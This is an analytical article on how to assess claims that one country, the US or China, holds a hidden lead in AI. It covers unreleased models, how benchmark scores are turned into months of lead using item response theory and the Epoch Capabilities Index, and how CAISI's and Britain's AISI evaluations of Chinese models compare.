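# Judging Claims That One Country's AI Is Secretly Ahead

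## What a hidden lead is and what a claim of one must specify

A hidden lead is the part of one country's advantage in artificial intelligence that its public releases do not show. Outsiders compare countries mainly by testing the models that companies have released, and by that measure the United States has been ahead of China for years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model to top its capability index from 2023 to late 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. But a company can have a better model than the one it sells, and a government could in principle have one that the public doesn't know about. In late 2026 many people think the public comparison is misleading, but they disagree about which country it favors.

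Some people worry that China has a secret advantage in AI that tests miss. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the policy institute GovAI and does not share this worry, traces it to the "DeepSeek shock", the alarm that followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. The worry matters for policy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that if they slow down more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. By this argument, if the true lead is smaller than the visible one, American companies have less room to slow down.

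The opposite claim is that American companies hold models much stronger than anything they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources did not say how much more powerful. The one piece of hard evidence is that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood unproved for more than 150 years.

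Both countries may be holding something back, so the hidden lead is the gap between the dates on which they actually had a capability, minus the gap between the dates on which they released it.

### Some terms

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. In everyday use, the word covers only released models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, for example, describes frontier models as the most advanced systems currently available. That usage leaves out the unreleased models in dispute, so it helps to call the best released model the "public frontier" and keep "frontier" for the best model anywhere.

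A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek's R1, roughly a fifth as much. Epoch AI rates its confidence in each estimate and gives no figure for most of the big American releases of late 2025.

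An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Epoch AI notes, while the leading American ones are closed. But a company can publish one model's weights without revealing anything about its next model, so open releases don't show that Chinese companies are hiding nothing.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model, using text R1 had produced to further train a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen series. Distillation across borders is contentious. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. Distillation matters for hidden leads because a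 follower needs a model it can query, so it can't distill one kept inside the company that made it unless the model is stolen or leaked.

### Where in a model's life a lead can hide

A model has about six dates that could count as when it "came out", though people talk as if there were only one. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, shows how far apart these dates can be.

| Date in the model's life | Claude Mythos Preview | What outsiders could see |
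|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Before February 24, 2026, for an early version | Nothing |
| Staff use | February 24 | Nothing, barring leaks |
| Announcement | April 7 | Anthropic's own test scores |
| Limited access | April 7 | Findings from chosen partners and testers |
| Matched by a rival | By April 30, on cyberattack tests | A public model of similar skill in that one area |
| General release | June 9, in the form of a successor, Fable 5 | Everything except what the safeguards block |

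The lead was most clearly hidden during the first six weeks. Anyone who compared American and Chinese models on April 1 would have left out the strongest American model known to exist a week later. On April 7 Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results and describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The model was no longer secret, but Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners so that the software industry would have time to prepare. Willison (2026) defended that decision the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. From then until June, the public knew about the lead but could not test it.

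Fifteen weeks passed between staff use and general release, though the comparison is loose because Fable 5 was a new model. Nolan (2026) described it in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* as the first Mythos-class model on general sale. Other cases are in the same range. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says developers usually use models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

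A lead can stay hidden even after a general release. Anthropic released its June model in two configurations, giving the public Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and a few trusted partners Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned something similar for its Astra model in September 2026, a broad release with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers. A company can also keep its big model to itself and sell smaller ones distilled from it. One researcher interviewed for the study of views on automating AI research expected this, partly because selling the big model would let competitors distill it.

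Some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for systems that a company uses in-house for their entire lifetime. Outsiders will never have a release date to work backwards from for these systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the two comparable at finding security vulnerabilities, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Because OpenAI is also American, this ended Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in that area but did not affect the American lead over China. A national lead lasts until a developer in the other country matches the model.

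Heavy internal use does not make a model hidden, since a company can use a model to write its own code and sell the same model to everyone else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore reserves the term "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use, and these are the only models that add to a hidden lead.

### Four different claims

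"They're secretly ahead" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The best-documented claim of a hidden lead is that a company holds an unreleased model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) made the general case that August, pointing to an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics contest and that OpenAI would not release for months. A year later, Anthropic's risk report described an internal "Model 2" that staff used heavily and the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions. It gave a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 to Mythos. An unreleased model may therefore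 be publicly known, and it may not be much stronger than the public one.

A secret state project differs from a company's because no company would publish a risk report about it. Amodei's phrase about party-associated projects doesn't assert that a secret state project exists, since it could also describe ordinary commercial labs with official backing. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reported in September 2026 that researchers at top Chinese companies say they trail American labs by months or more. Their statements are decent evidence about their employers but weak evidence about a classified program, which they might know nothing about.

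Another charge is that a developer understates the chips or money it used. DeepSeek is the standard example. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* repeats the story that the company built R1 in two months for less than $6 million, on chips it was not supposed to have. Even if the cost figure was too low, no capability was hidden, because the model's abilities were visible the whole time. They would just be explained by more hardware and less efficiency than people believed. The lower efficiency would be evidence against China being further ahead than it looks, though people who find this charge persuasive sometimes present it as proof that China is.

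Finally, someone may claim that a country was ahead in the past, before anyone published anything. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published the idea, and the government kept it secret until 1997. In AI, the six weeks before April 7, 2026 are a small example, already settled. These claims are the easiest to check in the end, because documents surface and people retire and talk. They are little help in judging who is ahead today, except as a guide to how long such leads stay secret.

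### What makes a model a country's

People mean several things by "a country's AI", which is why few would say that Britain shared the world lead in late 2025, although Epoch AI's data can be read that way. The data list both the United States and the United Kingdom as Google DeepMind's country, which is reasonable because the laboratory has its headquarters in London and its owner, Alphabet, is in California. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has the highest ECI score in the data for late 2025, at about 154, against about 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the margins of error overlap, so the order is not certain.

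AI work is usually assigned to the country where the company is based, and most statistics are compiled this way. Going by where the researchers work, or by where they come from, gives different results. Qian cites figures showing that Chinese-origin researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one six years later. Their work is American by workplace, and it would be odd to count it as a Chinese lead.

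Control of the chips matters more for future models than for current ones. A laboratory that rents its computing from abroad may own an excellent model but be unable to train the next one if the supplier's government objects. Judged by who controls its chips, Google DeepMind looks much more American than British, because its American parent company supplies the computing.

Security officials tend to care about the last test, whether the government can use the model, and a country can lead on the other tests without leading on this one. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company had refused the department on safety grounds. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). An unreleased Anthropic model would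 thus have added to America's lead if models are counted by where their developers are based, but it would have added rather little to what the Pentagon could do that month. No single test is right in general, but a lead on one doesn't justify conclusions that depend on another.

### Making a claim testable

A claim about a hidden lead is worth checking only if its author states who is ahead of whom, in which capability, by what measure, by how many months, and over what dates.

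The US government's verdict on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model is a good example of a well-specified claim, whether or not it is right. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, put it about eight months behind the leading US models across cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with DeepSeek's own report, which places the model roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That may be so, but CAISI named the model, the fields and the size of the gap, so a doubter knows what to check. The dispute is about the tests, and it hardly extends to mathematics, where CAISI also found V4 nearly level with the best models.

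The most damaging thing a claim can leave out is how the lead was measured. Britain's AISI, according to NDTV, judged V4 Pro comparable to closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview shows the problem more clearly. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 matched it on AISI's cyberattack tests and did slightly better on isolated expert-level tasks. But when Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, it found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend line and GPT-5.5 only two or three. So OpenAI had either caught up or was still four or five months behind, depending on the test. A developer's own tests may also stop detecting progress, as Anthropic admitted had happened with its most concrete task-based evaluations, which left it less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models.

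A claim of a lead must specify a date because rankings change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, as The Korea Times noted, because newer models had come out above it. The claim that China had the world's third-best model was true for only a matter of weeks.

The vaguest version of the first claim above is "China is secretly ahead in AI." Here is one way to make it specific.

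> By September 1, 2026, at least one developer based in China had an unreleased model that would score as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best model that any US-based developer had, released or not, on December 1, 2026.

The capability is general ability, the measure is the ECI, and the lead is three months between two fixed dates. "Based in China" defines nationality by the developer's address, so it covers state laboratories as well as companies. Because the claim includes models "released or not", the speaker must account for the ones that Mills's sources described, which are easy to overlook in the vague version. The new wording also makes it easier to see how much the speaker is claiming. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If that is a rough stand-in for China's public lag,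 a secret three-month lead would require hidden models about seven months ahead of China's public ones.

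## Turning benchmark scores into months of lead

The lead in time matters for policy, but benchmarks produce scores, usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Press reports often give only the gap in scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* covered Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which gave Anthropic's best model a lead of 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed". Some months later, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and then to 3%, after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a benchmark called LiveBench and an Anthropic model scored 83.4.

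A small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a lead of several months. Stanford's figure for March 2026 was a gap of 2.7%. That month, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's capability index stood at 148.2, a level American models had passed seven months earlier, on August 7, 2025, with GPT-5. The two gaps differ partly because they come from different tests, and partly because one measures a difference in scores and the other measures time.

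### Why percentages mislead

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form each test-taker has one number, an ability θ, and each task has one number, a difficulty δ. Then

chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units, 95% at three and 98% at four. Each additional unit of ability adds less to the chance of success, first 23 points, then 15, then 7, then 3.

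If two countries stayed exactly one unit apart for several years while both improved, the leader's score on a fixed test might rise from 73% to 98% while the other's rose from 50% to 95%. The gap would shrink from 23 points to 3 even though the second country hadn't caught up at all. This can't explain all of the narrowing in Bloomberg's figures, since scores in the low eighties are still some way below the ceiling, but it is a good reason not to assume that gaps of 15, 9 and 3 points will be followed by zero.

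Points on a leaderboard have the same problem, and its operators can also change the tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that on September 1, 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular composite ranking. By late November, the top Chinese model had 47 points and the top American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis had switched to a different set of tests and American companies had released stronger models, so nobody can tell from the 18-point gap alone how much of the change was real.

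### How the ECI works

The simple model assumes that all tests are equally good at telling models apart, and they aren't. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore adds a slope for each benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

σ(α × [C − D])

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. With a steep slope, scores climb quickly around the point where capability equals difficulty.

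Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Their slopes, which measure how sharply scores rise as models improve, are 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When a model's rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Five ECI points are a little over four months of progress at the recent pace of the frontier, so the same lead of about four months is a gap of 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI.

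Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table with many missing scores. The gaps don't matter much as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common, because those models' scores can be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out this approach, and the ECI applies it to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. A model gets an ECI only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or information about who made a model, so a steady rise in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

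The numbers are arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and when the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task (in human working time) that models could complete.

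New results can change a model's existing score even when the model stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.2's ECI was 144.6 in Epoch AI's data from late 2025 and 146.5 in the September 1, 2026 data. The difference equals about seven weeks of frontier progress, so anyone quoting an ECI gap should say which version of the data it comes from.

Converting points into months also requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The trend for models without this ability was 6 points a year. A seven-point deficit therefore equals six months at the new pace, down from 14 months at the old one.

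### Three ways to count the months

The most direct method is to pick a benchmark score and measure the time between when the leader's first model reaches it and when the follower's first model does. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on September 12, 2024, and it passed several such scores on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 passed a number of the same scores on January 20, 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later. An analyst can repeat this for many scores on many benchmarks and average the results.

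Threshold crossing doesn't require a theory of ability, but its results depend heavily on which models were tested. If nobody tested the first Chinese model that would have reached the threshold, China's crossing date is recorded too late and the gap looks too long. Leaving out the first American model that would have reached it makes the gap look too short.

Testing more models also gives a country an advantage, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one whose score was too high by chance. Suppose five American models and one Chinese model have the same true ability, and each score has an independent random error of about 1.5 ECI points, roughly what Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 implies. On average, the best American score will be about 1.7 points too high and the Chinese score will be about right, which creates a false lead of six weeks. Benchmarks usually cover more of the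 leader's models, so this error tends to lengthen the measured gap.

Another method compares the follower's model with two successive record-holders from the leading country, since its score will normally fall between theirs. Counting from the older, weaker one overstates the gap, because the follower has already beaten its score, while counting from the newer, stronger one understates it. The true gap should lie between the two estimates.

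Another method is to fit a line through the leader's records and find the date on which the line reached the follower's score. The table applies both methods to three Chinese releases, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and trend line. Each gap is measured as of the day of the Chinese release.

| Chinese release | ECI | Last US record below it | First US record above it | Bracket | By US trend line |
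|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | o1, December 17, 2024 | 1.1–4.3 months | 2.2 months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, June 10, 2025 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 5.7–7.6 months | 7.3 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 19, 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 5.2–6.0 months | 6.4 months |

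R1's lag is hard to measure. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview but was a better model, and the stronger o1 had come out only five weeks before it. The two estimates are far apart because no American company set a new record between September and December 2024.

A narrow bracket can be misleading too, because it treats the follower's score as exact. The bracket for Qwen3.7-Max is 5.2 to 6.0 months, but Epoch AI gives its score a 90% range of 151.9 to 155.6. The gap could be as long as 7.4 months at the bottom of that range, where the model's neighbors would be older, and as short as 3.4 months at the top.

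Trend lines reduce the effect of accidental differences in release dates and can show whether a gap is growing. But the result depends on the curve the analyst chose, and averaging can hide a real break in the trend. For Qwen3.7-Max, the line gives a longer gap than either end of the bracket because Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly below the American trend on the day it came out. Testing more models still favors the leader, because Epoch AI draws its line only through models that set a record on release, and those are the most likely to have had some luck.

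When the two countries' trend lines have different slopes, the lead in months depends on the score at which it is measured. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete half the time, and Tom's Hardware reported its result in September 2026 as a gap of 4.4 months. But Mozilla also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap shrinks by 1.6 months each time the task length doubles. If the gap is 4.4 months at the length closed models can now handle, it would be 6.0 months for tasks half as long and 2.8 months for tasks twice as long. Mozilla's lines would have open models drawing level after about 15 months, though that is a lot to infer from two fitted slopes.

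### Looking back and looking forward

People who ask how far behind China is may mean either of two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. All the gaps in the table above are backward-looking.

In a made-up example, country A's best model scores 160 today and country B's scores 153. A has been gaining 14 points a year and B has been gaining 10.

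- Backward-looking: A was at 153 half a year ago (7 ÷ 14), so B is 6 months behind.
- Forward-looking: B will reach 160 in 0.7 years (7 ÷ 10), so B is 8.4 months behind.

The backward-looking gap divides the score difference by the leader's pace, and the forward-looking gap divides it by the follower's. The two are equal only if both countries move at the same speed. If B sped up to 20 points a year, its forward-looking gap would fall to 4.2 months, while its backward-looking gap would still be 6. Neither figure is an estimate of when B will catch up, because A will have moved on by the time B reaches 160, and in the example as given B never catches up.

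In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both gaps from real scores in July 2026. The backward-looking gap, measured by trend line, was 6.1 months. The forward-looking gap was 11 months (uncertainty range 8.7 to 14.4), because the Chinese trend line would not reach an ECI of 161, the level scaling01 gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview, until March 2027. Using the trend line of one fast-improving company, Moonshot AI, instead of the whole country's reduced the forward-looking gap to 8.6 months. These figures are probably a little too long, because Epoch AI later scored Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese model, almost two points higher than scaling01 had assumed.

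Most published gaps are backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap is a forecast until it closes. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the forward-looking gap was 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that until January 2025, when R1's release made it a backward-looking gap.

On September 1, 2026, no Chinese model had reached the ECI of GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5. Those gaps had lasted 5.9, 4.3 and 2.8 months, and their final lengths were unknown. An average of completed gaps has to leave them out, even though they are the leads people most want to know about.

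The harm this does depends on how the analyst dates the gaps. If the analyst uses the leader's release date, recent leads look misleadingly short, because only those that ended quickly have a final figure. Using the follower's release date avoids this, since every gap is then complete when it enters the data, and 2024 can be fairly compared with 2026. But the average then describes only leads that have ended. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and at the end of that year Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had yet passed it. On the September 2026 scores, the first to do so was Kimi K2.5, after 9.4 months. An average of completed gaps on January 1, 2026 would have left out o3's lead, one of the longest.

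### The seven-month figure and what came after

Epoch AI's best-known estimate avoids part of this problem by calculating the gap for every day. For each date, Epoch took the highest ECI of any Chinese model so far and measured how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. It excluded the first model from each country because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. If Chinese companies stopped releasing models, the gap measured this way would grow by a day every day, whereas an average of completed gaps would stay the same.

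The average Chinese lag was seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The minimum is about the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Both lags are measured from the release of the American model that China had just matched. This gives the high end of the possible range, so seven months may slightly overstate the American lead on this index.

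The data behind that figure end in December 2025. A similar day-by-day count using the September 2026 scores, covering January 1 to September 1, 2026, gives an average lag of about six months when measured from the newer American neighbor and about seven from the older one. By this measure, the gap has hardly changed. Other tests give different results. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight Chinese models lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025, and that the lag had narrowed to four to seven months by July 2026.

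Epoch AI's newer average, four months for January 1 to May 28, 2026, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This differs slightly from the gap between China and America because a few strong Chinese models are closed. The figure also depends heavily on a lenient rule, which counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs in which Epoch AI resampled the benchmark data and refitted the index. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher would give six months. The average difference was 8 ECI points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

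Epoch AI's latest figure is narrower still, because it comes from an index of cybersecurity skills alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported this as a gap "in intelligence", which is a broader claim.

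The claim is that a Chinese developer was secretly three months ahead on September 1, 2026. On that date, the best Chinese model on general release was at a level that American companies had publicly passed 5.9 months earlier. For the claim to be true, hidden Chinese models would have to be about nine months ahead of the public ones, rather than the seven months implied by the rough four-month lag, even before allowing for unreleased American models.

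## Choosing tests that show the true size of the public gap

The 5.9 months in that calculation come from one index, and other evaluators got very different figures for roughly the same part of 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on April 24, is a good first example because so many people tested it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models on the Artificial Analysis index, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the first closed model with the same score. The US government's testing center, CAISI, put it about eight months behind. Both figures are backward-looking gaps in general ability.

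DeepSeek's own test results favor the lower number. CAISI (2026) noted that they put V4 Pro level with American models that were then about two months old. But according to *A week of new models*, a newsletter post from that week, the company's report describes V4 Pro as three to six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's and the US government's estimates of the lag therefore differed by two to five months, less than their benchmark scores suggest.

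### Where CAISI's eight months come from

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results into one score per model, using the simplest form of item response theory, which has no slope parameters. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, which came out one day before V4 Pro, scored 1260.

On this scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 therefore multiply the odds by 3<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 12.5. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves it 90% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it 42% of the time, and if GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it 89% of the time. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way, so the true multiple could be from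 about 10 to 16.

The eight-month figure comes from a different comparison. CAISI found that the American model V4 Pro most resembled was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries are also roughly eight months apart.

The scores on the nine benchmarks, in percent of tasks solved, are much less uniform than the single number.

| Benchmark | Field | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
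|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | No | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | No | 100 | 92 | 97 |
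| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by at least 33 points on the first three benchmarks and by at most 7 on the other six. It beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. An evaluator who had run only the last six would have agreed with DeepSeek's benchmark results and missed the large gap on the first three.

The bottom six tests are poor at telling these models apart. Scores on the three mathematics tests are close to the ceiling, where even large differences in ability barely show. FrontierScience isn't near its ceiling, but in CAISI's full table the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 74% on it, beating Opus 4.6, although CAISI rates GPT-5.4 mini 250 points lower overall. A test on which a much weaker model can score higher won't reveal a gap of a few months.

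### Is CAISI's number trustworthy?

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose political leaders want it to find that American AI is ahead. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". The Decoder suspected an agenda and pointed out that the gap was growing on CAISI's chart but roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index.

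CAISI's main defense is that it committed to its suite of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them. It could still have chosen the kind of test on which Chinese models usually do badly, since its 2025 evaluations had found their biggest shortfalls in software and cyber tasks. But if CAISI had rigged the suite, it would hardly have given mathematics a fifth of the weight, and it also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

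Open models can also score poorly because the evaluator set them up wrong. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. This is a good check against a broken setup, but it covers only one benchmark of science questions. It doesn't show that the setup worked properly for the long software and hacking tasks, where more can go wrong.

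CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so nobody can train on it, but outsiders also can't rerun it and have to trust CAISI's results. ARC-AGI-2 is less of a problem because a separate organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, holds the questions and also tests models on them.

The most serious weakness of this evaluation seems to be its small number of benchmarks. CAISI weights the five fields equally, and abstract reasoning and cyber had one benchmark each, so ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond each carry a fifth of the weight. PortBench carries a tenth, which means half of V4 Pro's score depends on the three tests where it did worst. CAISI also ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. With more benchmarks, the lag could well have been a month or two longer or shorter.

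### Published questions and secret ones

Contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data, raises the model's score without raising its ability. On a benchmark where scores rise as slowly as on WeirdML, about ten percentage points in four months, a score inflated by ten points can hide four months of lag. Developers can also practice for a test without seeing the questions. In *GLM-5.3*, from his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert observed that many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks they are behind on, and he called milder forms of this the industry standard. American companies do it as well, so the effect on the gap depends on whether one side's scores are more inflated than the other's.

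Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026). He applied the threshold-crossing method to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and measured about 110 gaps. Although the two groups share no benchmarks, both show a similar history, in which the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The analysis compares open models with closed ones, but limiting it to Chinese open models barely changes the results for the period since mid-2024.

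It is tempting to conclude that the private figure is the true one. But several problems with the analysis make the private gap look too long:

- Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, and the ARC-AGI questions pass through the companies' own servers whenever someone tests a closed model. If this helped anyone, it helped the American companies, whose models would then have crossed the thresholds too early.
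- To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A bug at the host can cost the model points, and it's hard to rule out.
- The private tests cover different subjects. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which had the largest gap, are private, so nobody can tell from these data whether secrecy or subject matter is responsible.

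CAISI's results suggest that the size of the gap depends in good part on a test's subject matter. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025, on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. It solved 40%, and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a public test of general knowledge, the two were half a point apart. Because Cybench's questions are public, secret questions can't explain the large gap there.

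The public data has problems too. Scores on some older benchmarks, such as GSM8K and MMLU, come mostly from developers' own reports, and developers choose settings that suit them. Claude Opus 4.7 also made the initial decision about which of the roughly 110 data points were good enough to keep, though Tveit Ihle's side overruled it several times, always to include a point.

Contamination makes the public gap look too short, and the problems listed above make the private gap look too long, so the best estimate of the general lag seems to be between the two (say, six to eight months for the spring of 2026). Tveit Ihle suspects that the lag on real work is longer, because the big American companies have more business customers and get more feedback from them. This is plausible but speculative, and benchmark data can't settle it.

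### The British cyber tests

Britain's AISI avoids contamination by writing its own tests, but these cover only cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. The first part had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. In the second part, models had to break into simulated company networks and move through them without help. One network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

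On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The lag was longer on the network attacks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

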